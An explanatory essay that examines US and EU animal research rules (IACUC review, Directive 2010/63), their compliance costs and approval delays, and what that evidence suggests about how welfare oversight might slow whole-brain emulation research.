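# What the compliance costs of animal research rules suggest about slowing brain emulation

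## What do animal research rules require, and why compare them with brain emulation?

A whole-brain emulation, or emulation, is software that reproduces the function of a particular brain by modelling its scanned structure in detail. Nobody has yet made a faithful one, even of a worm. The first will probably be animal emulations, which copy the brain of a fly, a fish or a mouse. A good enough copy may also reproduce the animal's ability to suffer. Experiments on it might then need the kind of welfare oversight that experiments on live mice have had for decades. People who want emulation soon fear that this oversight would delay emulation.

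Delay matters to them because some hope that emulation will arrive before other forms of advanced AI. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, describes two versions of this hope. In one, emulation is a different route to powerful AI, with values closer to human ones. In the other, it is a way to multiply trusted human thinking during a risky period. Emulation would have to arrive in time to serve either purpose.

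Animal research is the natural place to look for evidence of how much regulation might slow brain emulation, because governments have regulated it for decades while the science continued. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing what the rules make researchers do.

### What an emulation is, and why it might need protection

Sandberg's *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013) describes brain emulation as scanning a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that, when run, it behaves much as the original would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following the field's founding roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal chain of causes, at whatever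 level of biological detail its builders choose.

Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, because it never had the memory. The difference between imitating behavior and reproducing what causes it is what matters for welfare. A program that reproduces the circuits behind a real mouse's squeak might be a candidate for protection, while one that plays a squeak when the user clicks on a cartoon mouse is no more a candidate than a toy is.

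Building an emulation takes live animals. Researchers first record neural activity in a living brain, using fluorescent indicators or electrodes, and often switch chosen neurons on or off to see what changes. Then they chemically fix the dead animal's brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, image the sections and trace the wiring. Finally, they fit a computer model to the wiring and the recordings. By September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, neuroscientists had complete wiring diagrams for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. Animal welfare rules therefore already apply to emulation research when it collects data, but the later stage, when the animal is dead and the model is running, is new.

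Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, treats the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him arguing that someone who pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one, and that if the emulation could suffer, we should spare it where we can. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware of neurons, and not only on the functions they perform. An emulation would then have to copy the brain in much finer detail than its builders expect before it had any chance of feeling pain. The question of cost arises even if nobody settles whether emulations can feel, because regulators could choose to protect them while the doubt remains.

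### The 3Rs

Both the American and the European rules draw on the 3Rs: replacement, reduction and refinement. The British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed them in 1959, in *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*. Replacement means avoiding the use of animals, for example by testing a chemical for skin irritation on human skin cells grown in a dish instead of on rabbits. Reduction means using fewer animals. A team that tracks tumours by scanning the same ten mice every week needs far fewer mice than one that kills and dissects ten each week. Refinement means making the animals that are still used suffer less, for instance by giving a mouse painkillers before and after surgery.

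The rules already treat computer models as possible replacements for animals. The US Government Principles, a short list from 1985 that underlies the American rules, tell researchers to consider "mathematical models, computer simulation, and in vitro biological systems" when they plan animal work. Using a good mouse emulation would therefore be a way to comply with today's rules, but welfare oversight of emulations would make the emulation itself a protected subject.

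### The United States: a committee at every institution

Animal research in the US falls under two overlapping sets of federal rules. The Animal Welfare Act became law in August 1966, according to *Laws and Regulations* from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. The US Department of Agriculture administers the Act. NIH's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015), which rests on a 1985 statute, applies to work that the Public Health Service, of which NIH is a part, carries out or supports. Only the Policy covers mice bred for research, because it applies to any live vertebrate and the Act excludes them.

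Both rely on the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee, or IACUC, which reviews animal research at each institution. Under the Policy, the institution's chief executive appoints at least five members. They must include a veterinarian with laboratory animal experience, a scientist who has worked with animals, someone who works mainly outside science (such as a lawyer or member of the clergy) and someone with no other tie to the institution. One person can fill more than one of these roles. Under the Animal Welfare Act regulations, the member with no other tie to the institution is meant to represent the community's interest in the animals' welfare, and no more than three members may come from the same administrative unit.

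Institutions can also create a self-imposed burden by adding requirements that the law does not impose. As a small example, NIH's *Guidelines for Animal Care and Use Committee Membership* (2025), which govern the agency's own laboratories, call for a safety specialist on every committee.

The committee's main work is reviewing protocols, the written plans of animal work. The NIH Policy offers two routes:

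- **Designated review.** Every member receives a list of proposed projects. If nobody wants a full discussion, the chair assigns at least one qualified member, who can approve the protocol, require changes or send it to the full committee. That reviewer cannot turn it down.
- **Full committee review.** Any single member can demand this. The project then needs a majority vote at a meeting where more than half the committee is present, and only this route can end in refusal.

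After approving a protocol, the committee must review any significant change to it, and can suspend work that departs from the rules. At least every six months, the committee inspects all animal facilities and reviews the institution's entire animal programme. It must also completely review each protocol at least every three years. The Department of Agriculture adopted the same interval in a rule published in the Federal Register (2021), dropping a separate continuing review that it considered redundant.

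The Policy's criteria for approval concern how scientists treat the animals. For example, scientists must keep pain as low as sound research design allows, and the people doing the surgery must be qualified. The Government Principles add that procedures should be designed with "due consideration" of their relevance to health, knowledge or the good of society. But the criteria don't require the committee to formally weigh the value of the science against the suffering, whereas European rules make that step compulsory.

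### Europe: permission from a public authority

European countries have had a common law on animal experiments since 1986. Olsson, da Silva and colleagues (2017) explain in *Protecting Animals and Enabling Research in the European Union* that its purpose was to create equal conditions across the member states, and that high welfare standards became a key aim when lawmakers began revising it in 2002. The revision produced the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which has applied since 2013 through each country's own laws. It covers live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. A "procedure" is any scientific or educational use that may hurt the animal at least as much as the skilled insertion of a needle. Killing an animal solely for its tissue does not count as a procedure.

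The Directive requires breeders, suppliers and users of laboratory animals to be authorised, and staff to be trained and supervised until they have shown that they are competent. Each project also needs its own authorisation before it starts. A "competent authority" designated by the member state evaluates the proposal. It checks the scientific case and the use of the 3Rs, and carries out a harm-benefit analysis to judge whether the expected results justify the pain and distress.

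The authority also assigns each procedure to a severity class. "Non-recovery" means that the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. The other classes are "mild" (a scan under sedation), "moderate" (most surgery with proper pain relief) and "severe" (inescapable electric shocks, or poisoning tests that end in death). The rules ban severe suffering that is likely to last and that nobody can relieve, except under a safeguard clause for exceptional cases.

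The authority reviews some projects after they finish, checking whether they met their aims, how much the animals suffered and what later projects could do better. This retrospective assessment is mandatory for all work on primates and all severe procedures. For other projects the authority decides case by case, and countries may exempt those with only mild or non-recovery procedures.

Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires separate licences for the person, the project and the place. Understanding Animal Research's *European Directive 2010/63* describes British law as much stricter than the European framework of 1986. The UK wrote the 2010 Directive into domestic law in 2012 and removed the references to it in 2019, but British scientists still work under a similar system outside the European Union.

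### One mouse experiment, twice

A neuroscientist who wants the kind of data an emulation would need might plan an experiment on twenty mice. She would put a small glass window in each mouse's skull, record neurons in the visual cortex while the mouse watches moving patterns, then kill the mouse and map the wiring of the same patch of cortex.

At an American university, she applies to NIH for a grant. Her application gives the species and the number of mice, explains why she needs them, and describes the surgery, the pain relief and the method of killing. The university must already have an "Assurance" on file with NIH, a written commitment to follow the Policy. She also submits a protocol to the IACUC. No member calls for a full meeting, so the chair sends the protocol to one reviewer, who wants a longer course of painkillers and a better reason for using twenty mice rather than twelve.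 She revises it and the reviewer approves it. NIH will normally accept proof of this approval any time before it makes the award, so the committee can review the protocol while other scientists are still judging the grant. If she later wants to add a second operation, she goes back to the committee.

At a university in the European Union, the building is already authorised and she has completed her training. The university's animal-welfare body, an in-house group that every user of animals must set up, advises on the 3Rs. She sends the authority a project proposal, details of her procedures and statistics, and a plain-language summary for publication. The Directive lists craniotomy, the opening of the skull, as an example of moderate surgery, so her project would probably be classed as moderate. The authority weighs the harm to the mice against what she might learn from the recordings, and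 decides whether to require a retrospective assessment. It must answer within 40 working days of receiving a complete application. Its permission can last up to five years, but any change that might worsen the mice's welfare needs a new evaluation.

She does not need new permission for each mouse or recording session in either place. The unit of approval is what one permission covers, and here it is a whole protocol or project lasting years. Her compliance costs would be far higher if she had to submit a new application for every session, even with the same form and reviewer.

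### Four things a rule can do to research

Her experiment also shows different ways a rule can hold research back. A rule's *compliance cost* is the staff time and money spent on meeting it, whether or not the research is delayed. Here, that includes the hours that she, the veterinarian and the reviewers spend. *Approval delay* is how long waiting for permission postpones work that could otherwise have gone ahead. If the committee takes six weeks but her grant money is three months away, the approval delay is zero, but the compliance cost is unchanged.

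She might also look at the paperwork and decide to work on fruit flies, which neither regime protects, or take a job in a country with lighter rules. This is *redirection*, a change of species, method, question or country made because of a rule. It is easy to miss because committees' figures don't include scientists who never apply. Finally, there is *prohibition*, usually through a category ban, which forbids a whole class of subjects or experiments without a review of each project. The Directive bars experiments on great apes in this way, with a narrow exception for emergencies. If she had proposed to record from chimpanzees, the ban would have prevented the experiment with almost no paperwork.

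## How can one tell whether welfare rules slowed research?

A rule slowed research if the same research would have gone faster without it, but nobody gets to observe that alternative. The neuroscientist with the twenty mice runs her experiment once, under whatever rules her country has. To work out how much the rules slowed her, someone has to compare her work with a substitute for the missing alternative, such as a similar field that the rules don't cover. Most of the figures people quote about the burden of animal regulation don't include such a comparison. They are still useful, but each covers only part of what a slowdown would involve.

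### What the usual measures capture

The easiest method is to ask researchers how many hours they spend on protocols, as several American surveys have done. This is a reasonable way to estimate the time compliance takes, but it suffers from self-report bias. People with a grievance are more likely to reply, and they may remember an irritating task as longer than it was. They may also count work they would have done anyway, such as calculating how many mice the study needs.

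Survey results are also hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2017), which reviewed the Directive's first years, drew on 889 replies from laboratories and breeders, 34% of them from France. Respondents could answer that a new measure had "no impact", which might mean that it had failed or that their country already had it. When asked whether the Directive had improved the quality of science, 40% agreed and 18% disagreed, but many of those who disagreed explained that they had already worked under similar procedures.

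The main thing to check about a cost figure is whether it is gross or net. Gross cost is everything an institution spends on meeting the rule. Net cost subtracts what it would have spent anyway and whatever the rule saves. Suppose a protocol takes 30 hours to write, of which 15 are ordinary planning, and one review in ten catches a design flaw that would have wasted 40 hours, an average saving of 4 hours per protocol. In staff time, the gross figure is 30 hours per protocol and the net figure is 11. Such savings are plausible, since some laboratories told the Commission that less stressed animals gave less variable data.

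Welfare rules can still have a net cost. The UK Government's (2011) impact assessment for the Directive estimated that adopting only the minimum requirements would have a net cost of £35.7 million over ten years. This forecast depends on which benefits officials could price. Higher spending alone also doesn't show that research slowed, since a university may hire a compliance officer while its scientists carry on at the same speed.

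Authorities' records of how long approvals took don't depend on anyone's memory. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020), German authorities took more than 40 days over 79% of their decisions in 2017, while British authorities took that long over one of 587. But the records don't show whether a scientist was ready to start, and they leave out the weeks spent drafting the application. Comparing the number of projects doesn't help either, because countries define a project differently. Refusals are rare partly because applicants revise their plans, or withdraw them before the authority formally refuses.

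Publications are closer to what people care about, but they appear years after the work. Partly for this reason, the European Commission thought in 2017 that it was far too early to measure the Directive's effect on scientific quality. Many experiments also never reach a journal. *Web-based survey among animal researchers on publication practices* cites a 2012 survey of Dutch animal researchers in which only half of the results had been published. And a scientist who switches from mice to flies because of the paperwork may publish as many papers as before, so counting papers would not reveal the switch.

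A fall in the number of animals used is probably the weakest evidence of lost science. The 3Rs are meant to reduce that number, and a study that uses fewer animals may teach scientists just as much. The number can also fall because animals are harder to get. The National Academies' *Nonhuman Primate Models in Biomedical Research* (2023) describes how the pandemic and a Chinese export ban, neither of them a welfare rule, disrupted the supply of monkeys for American research. The totals also depend on what is counted. Europe's annual statistics leave out animals that are bred and killed without being used in procedures, of which there were about 12.6 million in 2017. A steady number of animals doesn't rule out a slowdown either, because each experiment could be starting later.

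Finally, one can look at where researchers work. Bressers, van den Elzen and colleagues (2019), in *Policy driven changes in animal research practices*, asked scientists who worked with animals whether they would consider moving if their country no longer allowed their research. 46% said they would consider moving themselves or their research, 23% said maybe and 31% said no. The question was about a ban, so the result is weak evidence of how scientists respond to a slow committee, and considering a move is much easier than making one. But many who answered "no" or "maybe" added that they would collaborate with laboratories abroad instead, and tracking scientists' addresses would miss those experiments.

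Even when research does move, the reason is often unclear. *The fate of surplus laboratory animals* reports that many European scientists have moved monkey experiments to China, and cites social and political pressure as a cause alongside the Directive. The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis, for example, left a Max Planck institute in Germany to co-direct a primate centre in Shanghai, but his move can't be attributed to licensing alone. *Invasive Research on Non-Human Primates* recounts that secret filming in the laboratory in 2014 had led to an official investigation, although the accusations came to nothing.

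### How much a wait adds

Some of the slowdown can be worked out from first principles. Suppose a project lasts *T* weeks once it starts, and approval takes *w* weeks. A share *p* of that wait overlaps with other necessary work, such as hiring a technician. Only the rest of the wait postpones the finish, so approval lengthens the project by the fraction

(1 − *p*)*w* / *T*

The Directive authorises projects for up to five years, or 260 weeks, and the normal limit on the wait for approval is 40 working days, or eight weeks. If a five-year project waits the full eight weeks and no other work overlaps with the wait, the delay adds 8/260, or about 3%, to the project's length. If half of the wait overlaps with other work, it adds about 1.5%. If all of it does, approval adds no delay, however slow the authority is.

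The result depends heavily on *T*. If the scientist needed a separate eight-week approval before every 13-week experiment, and could do nothing useful while waiting, each experiment would take 62% longer. She could avoid much of this delay by applying for the next experiment while running the current one, but only if she already knew what the next one should be. If a change of plan requires an amendment that stops a five-year project for four weeks, that adds another 1.5%.

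A whole field slows down less than its regulated projects do, because some of its work needs no permission. Let *f* be the share of the field's work that is under review, and *s* the stretch factor, meaning how many times longer that work takes because of review. The field as a whole then takes

1 − *f* + *fs*

times as long as it would have. If half the work needs approval and *s* is 1.03, the answer is 1.015, a slowdown of 1.5%. Paperwork can go into *s* as well: a scientist who loses 5% of her working hours to forms, and doesn't make them up in the evenings, needs 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as long.

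This formula treats the field's tasks as if people did them one after another, but in practice they do many at once. If everyone else is waiting for the animal data, the field may slow by nearly the full factor *s*, but if the data usually arrive early, the field may not slow at all. The formula also doesn't work for a ban, because the forbidden work never finishes, or for redirection, because the scientist finishes something else.

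### Studies with a comparison group

Economists generally use difference-in-differences to measure a slowdown instead of calculating one. They take the change in a regulated group after a rule takes effect and subtract the change over the same years in a similar group that the rule doesn't apply to.

A study of dangerous pathogens shows why any decline in less regulated research should be subtracted. CIDRAP (2010), the infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, summarised the study, which was led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University and examined American security laws passed in 2001 and 2002. Anthrax research produced 17 papers per million dollars of US funding before 2002 and 3 afterwards. Ebola research fell from 14 to 6. But research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the strictest controls, also fell, from 26 to 17. Had anthrax research declined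 in the same proportion, it would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars, so the laws can explain at most the gap between 11 and 3, and probably less. The team could not match funding to particular papers, and the field was expanding, so papers per dollar might have dropped because new money arrived faster than scientists could use it.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) argue in *Growing Stem Cells* that a better comparison needs a rule that takes scientists by surprise and has a clear starting date. It also needs a comparison field that resembled the regulated one beforehand, with good reason to think that the two would have developed alike. They studied the Bush administration's August 2001 restrictions on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research, which rested on ethical objections. They mainly compared this field with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that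 was another recent breakthrough. By tracing who cited each field's founding papers, they estimated that American stem cell output fell 35–40% below what they would otherwise have expected. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003, after which output recovered, led by elite universities and by Americans working with foreign partners. So an ethical restriction can do measurable damage to research, at least for a few years. However, withholding money from a type of research is closer to a category ban than to reviewing each project.

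Safety rules for chemistry laboratories are the nearest analogue to animal review that has a comparison group. A research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles died in January 2009 after a laboratory fire, and the university system responded with more inspections, more training and stricter protocols. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) compares 512 of the system's "wet" chemistry laboratories, which handle chemicals or biological material, with 80 "dry" ones, which do theory and computation, from 2004 to 2017. After 2008 the wet laboratories published about 3% fewer papers a year than the comparison predicted, a difference that was not statistically significant. There was a slight dip in 2012–2015, also not statistically significant, and then a recovery.

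Many scientists had believed that safety rules reduced their output, so this result is some reason to discount self-reports. But the hours they complained about were real. Galasso and colleagues use a simple model to explain how such hours can fail to reduce output. A researcher divides effort between research, *r*, and safety, *s* (here an amount of effort, not a stretch factor), and the best choice of research effort is *r* = 1 − *ρs*. Safety work crowds out research if *ρ* is positive and helps it if *ρ* is negative, for example by preventing accidents that shut the laboratory. A result near zero could mean that the two effects cancel out, so that safety work has a gross cost but little net cost. The university also bought protective equipment and simplified its forms, so the estimate includes the effect of this help as well as that of the rules themselves.

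Laboratories that had used dangerous chemicals most heavily cut back on flammable compounds and on hazardous ones they had not used before, although their broad research topics stayed the same. A study that only counted papers would have missed this change in methods. *Science under Threat* (2026) measures changes in topic separately from changes in output, comparing economists in the United States with those in Britain after political pressure on certain subjects in 2025. Papers on gender, race or the environment declined more than other papers, though the estimate of the difference was imprecise.

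Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the wider web found no study that uses a comparison group to estimate how an animal welfare rule changed research output. The closest in subject, *The Scientific Return of Biodiversity Conservation*, concerns conservation rather than the treatment of laboratory animals. It estimates that fishing bans along the Yangtze raised the number of funded research programmes on the affected species by 21.5%, apparently because there were more fish to study. The US Congress once ordered a related study, in the farm bill that exempted laboratory-bred rats, mice and birds from the Animal Welfare Act. The bill told the National Academy of Sciences to examine how researchers use these animals, but according to Agres, in *Lab animal study sidelined*, agencies declined to pay for the study and the Academy did not carry it out.

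### A study that would settle the matter

EU member states put the Directive into national law at different times, which provides something close to the necessary experiment. The deadline was 10 November 2012, but several countries were late. Agence Europe's *Hungary must act to protect laboratory animals* (2013) reported that Hungary still had not complied in May 2013. Italy postponed its date from December 2013 to February 2014, according to a Parlement.com notice titled *Environment*. The last country finished in spring 2015. An economist could compare animal laboratories in early and late countries, before and after each change. Including laboratories in the same countries that use only cell cultures in the comparison would help to remove the effect of national budget cuts.

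The Directive's effect on research is hard to measure. Scientists had known its text since 2010, so they could prepare for it or rush applications in before it took effect. Projects approved under the old law could continue until the end of 2017, so many laboratories came under the new rules years after the official date. Countries that already reviewed projects carefully had little to change, while others had to build a system from scratch. There are also few countries to compare. *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)* (2026), which examined a different EU regulation across 24 countries, could not rule out an effect too small for its sample to detect or separate the regulation's effects from those of the pandemic.

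Another option is to study a field that the Directive newly covered, for example by comparing squid and octopus laboratories with sea slug laboratories, which remained outside the rules. This comparison would be cleaner, but there may be too few such laboratories to learn much from it.

In either design, the effect is likely to be too small to detect easily. An eight-week wait lengthens a five-year project by about 3% at most, and Galasso and colleagues could not distinguish a 3% difference from chance with almost 600 laboratories. A study that used only publication counts would therefore need a much larger sample. It would be better to record when the grant arrived, when the scientist applied, when the authority approved the project and when the first procedure took place, along with what else the team was waiting for. Researchers could then directly estimate *p*, the share of the wait that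 did not delay the project.

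## How much time and money does committee review take in the United States?

American scientists with federal grants estimate that they spend about 42% of their research time on administrative requirements, including grant applications, budgets, hiring and many other tasks. Animal rules probably account for 1 to 5 of those 42 percentage points, and more likely close to 1. Universities also pay for the review committees and their staff. At the few universities that publish their records, a new protocol usually takes one to two months to approve.

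### Where the 42% comes from

The Federal Demonstration Partnership is a group of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to cut the paperwork attached to federal grants. In 2005 it invited 23,325 faculty members at 73 institutions to answer questions about their federally funded projects. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) reports that 6,081 of them (26%) gave valid responses. On average they said that administration took up 42% of the time they spent on these projects. The *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports 13,453 responses to the Partnership's next survey, with the same response rate and the same average. A further survey in 2018 found an average of about 44%.

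Roughly three quarters of the scientists invited in 2005 and 2012 didn't reply, so self-report bias could be large. The match between the two years is also weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the totals might well have differed if scientists had counted the same tasks in both. According to Rockwell, the 2005 figure left out the writing of new grant applications, which was the largest single item in 2012, at 15.4% of research time. Administration after the award took 13.6%, progress and final reports 7.6%, and administration before the award 5.7%.

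The 2012 survey listed 23 kinds of administrative duty, including dealing with an IACUC. A quarter of respondents had this duty, and 79% of those said that it took at least "some" time away from active research, compared with 69% for the committees that oversee research on human subjects and 43% for biosafety. Schneider and colleagues call this a "substantial" workload, although "some" was only the midpoint of a five-point scale. The answers are good evidence that scientists find animal review more burdensome than most other requirements, but they don't show how many hours it takes.

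Scientists who reported a substantial IACUC workload then rated the separate tasks, from 1 (no time taken from research) to 5 (very much).

| Task | Average rating | Share reporting a substantial workload |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing protocols for initial review | 3.62 | 90% |
| Annual reviews and three-year rewrites | 3.38 | 82% |
| Revisions that reviewers request | 3.29 | 78% |
| Training in animal care and use | 2.75 | 56% |
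| Federal requirements such as tracking animal numbers | 2.63 | 51% |
| Keeping veterinary records | 2.25 | 38% |

Most of the burden is therefore writing, and most of the writing concerns the protocol. Some of that writing is no longer required, because the Department of Agriculture dropped its annual review in 2021. Scientists who worked with human subjects could also rate "waiting for feedback from review", and gave it 3.00, but those who worked with animals were not asked about it. The survey therefore covers the burden of compliance but has almost no information on approval delays.

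### How much of it is due to animals

Schneider and colleagues did not separately calculate how much time animal rules take, but they grouped scientists by their duties, and comparing two of the groups gives a rough estimate. Scientists with little beyond the common duties (managing money, managing staff and reporting how people divided their hours among grants) spent 60% of their research time on active research. Another group had these duties plus animal review and laboratory safety. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference between their percentages would be the share of research time taken by the extra duties.

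The table with the necessary figures probably has some of its row labels in the wrong places. Its "Safety/Animals" row covers 1,093 people, or 9% of respondents, who spent 55% of their time on active research. But a chart in the same report puts the animal and safety group at 13% of respondents. *Results of the 2012 Faculty Workload Survey (FWS)* (Schneider 2013), an earlier presentation of the same data, lists 1,668 people in that group and 1,093 in a different group, whose extra duties were things like declaring conflicts of interest. In the later table, the row with 1,668 people is labelled "Human Subjects" and shows 59% active research.

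The time spent on progress reports also suggests a mix-up. It was 9% in the row labelled "Safety/Animals" and 5% in the row with 1,668 people, while the average in biology and biomedical science, where most animal research takes place, was about 6%. So the gap is most likely 60 minus 59, or 1 percentage point. If the printed label is right, the gap is 5 points.

Both numbers are rough measures of the burden of the animal rules. The percentages are rounded, so a gap of 1 point could be anything from zero to two. In the animal and safety group, 99% had general laboratory safety duties and 88% had biosafety duties, but only 69% dealt with an IACUC, so part of the gap is due to safety work on chemicals and microbes. But the group's average also includes many people who had no animal paperwork, so it understates the burden on those who did.

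The groups also differ in field and funder. The 1,668 scientists spent four percentage points more of their time on grant proposals and four points less on reports than scientists who had only the common duties. Animal rules can't explain most of that, although grant applications need a section on the animals. When only pre-award and post-award administration is compared, where most IACUC work belongs, the gap between the groups is still 1 point, or 3 points if the printed label is correct.

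Another limitation is that this group seems to have included only a little over a third of the scientists with IACUC duties, based on multiplying the group sizes on Schneider's slides by the share of each group that dealt with an IACUC. About half were in groups with heavier loads, for example because they also worked with human subjects or under national security rules. Those groups spent 54% of their time on active research. Animal rules may account for some of their 6-point gap, and may take more time when a scientist already deals with several other offices, but the survey can't separate the causes.

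Scientists in the 2012 survey thought that adequate administrative help would cut the 42% to about 31% and give them back roughly four hours a week. At that rate, one percentage point is about 20 minutes a week and five points are a little under two hours. A scientist who spends 59% of her time on active research instead of 60% needs about 2% longer to do the same work, and one who spends 55% needs about 9% longer. These figures don't subtract any offsetting benefits.

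### What the institutions spend

Scientists' own hours don't include the work of reviewing their protocols. The fullest account of that work dates from 1995, when seven large research universities tried to estimate what it cost them to comply with federal animal rules. The National Research Council's *Regulatory Concerns* (2000) describes the results from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The university employed the equivalent of eight full-time staff to support its committees by processing protocols, visiting animal facilities and teaching researchers the rules. Faculty on the committees spent another 4,000 hours a year, equivalent to two more full-time jobs. On average, faculty and staff spent 19 hours on each protocol.

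The 19 hours leave out the cost of sending staff to training courses and the time scientists spent writing and revising their protocols, which nobody tried to estimate. But a protocol can last three years, and the reviewers' work averaged about six hours a year over that period.

In a 1999 survey, 31 of 48 institutions reported annual IACUC budgets of more than $50,000, and the highest budget was about $301,000. Institutions with large animal programmes budgeted an average of $164,000 a year, and those with small programmes budgeted an average of $63,000. Small programmes generally paid more in proportion to their research funding, probably because they need a veterinarian, a committee and twice-yearly inspections however few projects they run. The cost per project of any similar system would depend partly on how many projects shared it.

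These budgets left out faculty time and are now more than 25 years old. More recently, in fiscal year 2026, the animal research office at Washington University in St. Louis had 707 approved protocols from 496 lead scientists, according to the university's *IACUC Metrics*. The office processed 2,082 submissions that year and carried out 3,250 inspections of facilities and laboratories, or about nine a day.

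### How long approval takes

Some universities publish the time between a scientist submitting a protocol and the committee approving it. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Processing Stats Report 2021* is the most detailed because it separates the stages. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* covers the Indianapolis campus, and WashU's *Fiscal Year 2023 IACUC Office Metrics* lets readers follow one office over several years.

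| Institution | Period | Type of review | Calendar days to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical College of Wisconsin | 2021 | Designated reviewer | 27 (median), 34 (mean) |
| Medical College of Wisconsin | 2021 | Full committee | 43 (median), 49 (mean) |
| Indiana University | July 2024 – March 2025 | Designated reviewer | 47–55 (quarterly medians), 50–69 (quarterly means) |
| WashU | Fiscal 2023 | All protocols | 37 |
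| WashU | Fiscal 2026 | All protocols | 49 |

Institutions that choose to publish their review times may be faster than the rest, so these figures are not national averages. The published times are close to the European limit of eight weeks.

For much of the review time, the protocol is with a veterinarian or the scientist rather than the committee. Protocols handled by a designated reviewer at the Medical College of Wisconsin spent an average of 10 days with a veterinarian, 7 with the committee member, and about 12 back with the scientist, who had been asked for changes. Florida State University's *ACUC Review Time Data* includes three protocols that took 93, 137 and 178 business days, and the university attributes those delays to the investigators' response times. This waiting is still partly a result of review, since without a committee nobody would have asked for changes. But a scientist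 who takes a month to respond was probably not in a hurry to start.

Dividing the wait by the length of the project, as before, gives an upper limit on the delay. If the scientist can do nothing useful while waiting for approval of a new three-year protocol, a 49-day wait adds about 4.5% to the project's length, and a 27-day wait adds about 2.5%. The real delay is usually smaller, because the committee can review the protocol while the funder is still deciding. A renewal needn't cause any delay if the scientist submits it before the old protocol expires.

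Scientists face a trade-off between paperwork and delay. A scientist who submits her protocol early will have it ready when the money arrives, but most applications fail, and then her work on the protocol is wasted. The seven universities in the 1995 study wanted committees to skip protocols for grants that NIH's scientific reviewers had already judged unfundable, which would have spared the committees 10–50% of the protocols submitted for NIH funding. A scientist who waits for good news from the funder before writing her protocol avoids the wasted work, but committee review may then delay her research.

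Amendments to approved protocols are much more common than new protocols. In fiscal 2022, WashU's *IACUC Metrics* recorded 221 protocol approvals and 1,977 amendment approvals, nearly three amendments for each of the 699 protocols then in force. Office staff handled the simplest amendments in about two days, while those that needed a committee member or the full committee took 25 days, rising to 29 by 2026. If all work stopped for 29 days, a three-year project would take 2.6% longer, but scientists can normally continue work the committee has already approved. Amendments delay exploratory research more than routine testing, because the next step in exploratory research often depends on a result that nobody could have predicted when the protocol was written.

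### Requirements that institutions add themselves

Some of this work isn't required by law. In *The cost of self‐imposed regulatory burden in animal research*, Thulin, Bradfield and colleagues (2014) argue that many institutions raise their own costs with overly complex compliance organisations and unnecessary policies. *Assessing the satisfaction and burden within an academic animal care and use program* (Norton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2017), a survey at Duke University, starts from the observation that institutions working under the same standards differ in how many constraints they add.

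The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of American research institutions, has the best evidence on how common this is. COGR (2018) asked its 188 members whether they had dropped various steps that federal rules did not require, and 94 replied. Only 47% had stopped renewing protocols every year where the law did not require it. For experiments that might hurt mice or other species not covered by the Animal Welfare Act, 24% had stopped requiring a literature search for less painful alternatives, and 62% intended to keep requiring one. A third let scientists update a protocol at its three-year review instead of rewriting it.

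Institutions were more willing to use shortcuts that federal agencies had explicitly offered. Two thirds sent protocols to a designated reviewer by default, 77% let a veterinarian clear certain changes under policies the committee had already approved, and 93% let staff or a veterinarian handle small changes.

Some administrators said they kept the additional steps because a single standard for all species was less confusing and made violations less likely. Others cited their software, or did not want to suggest that a mouse's welfare mattered less than a rabbit's. Many didn't think the steps were a burden, but COGR had surveyed administrators, and the scientists who fill in the forms might have disagreed.

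It is also not always clear whether a burden is legally required or self-imposed. Federal rules allow an approximate number of animals, yet only 44% of institutions let scientists give an approximate number or a range. Two institutions said that Department of Agriculture inspectors had objected when approximate numbers came up. An institution that asks for an exact number after such a visit goes beyond the written law, but it does so in response to the people who enforce that law. Estimates of compliance burden based only on the text of a law are therefore likely to be too low.

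Some additional requirements may also be worth the time they take. One institution told COGR that asking for exact numbers makes some scientists think harder about their experimental plan. COGR counted how many institutions had each requirement, but not the hours it took or the mistakes it caught, so its survey can't show what share of the total burden is wasteful.

### Attempts to reduce the burden

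In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which gave NIH two years to work with the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration to review the rules on laboratory animals. The agencies were to reduce the administrative burden on investigators while still protecting animals and the integrity of research.

NIH's progress page *21st Century Cures Act*, last updated in April 2026, lists what has happened since. NIH moved its annual reporting period to match the Department of Agriculture's. It let institutions reuse parts of their accreditation documents, explained how to check that a grant and a protocol describe the same work, and, with the Department, clarified who may carry out inspections. Several changes that would affect scientists more directly were unfinished. NIH stopped taking comments on streamlined protocol review in October 2023 but had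 not published the final guidance by April 2026. Guidance on which activities need no committee review was also pending. Researchers had asked NIH to start covering zebrafish larvae when they begin to feed rather than when they hatch, but NIH kept hatching as the threshold.

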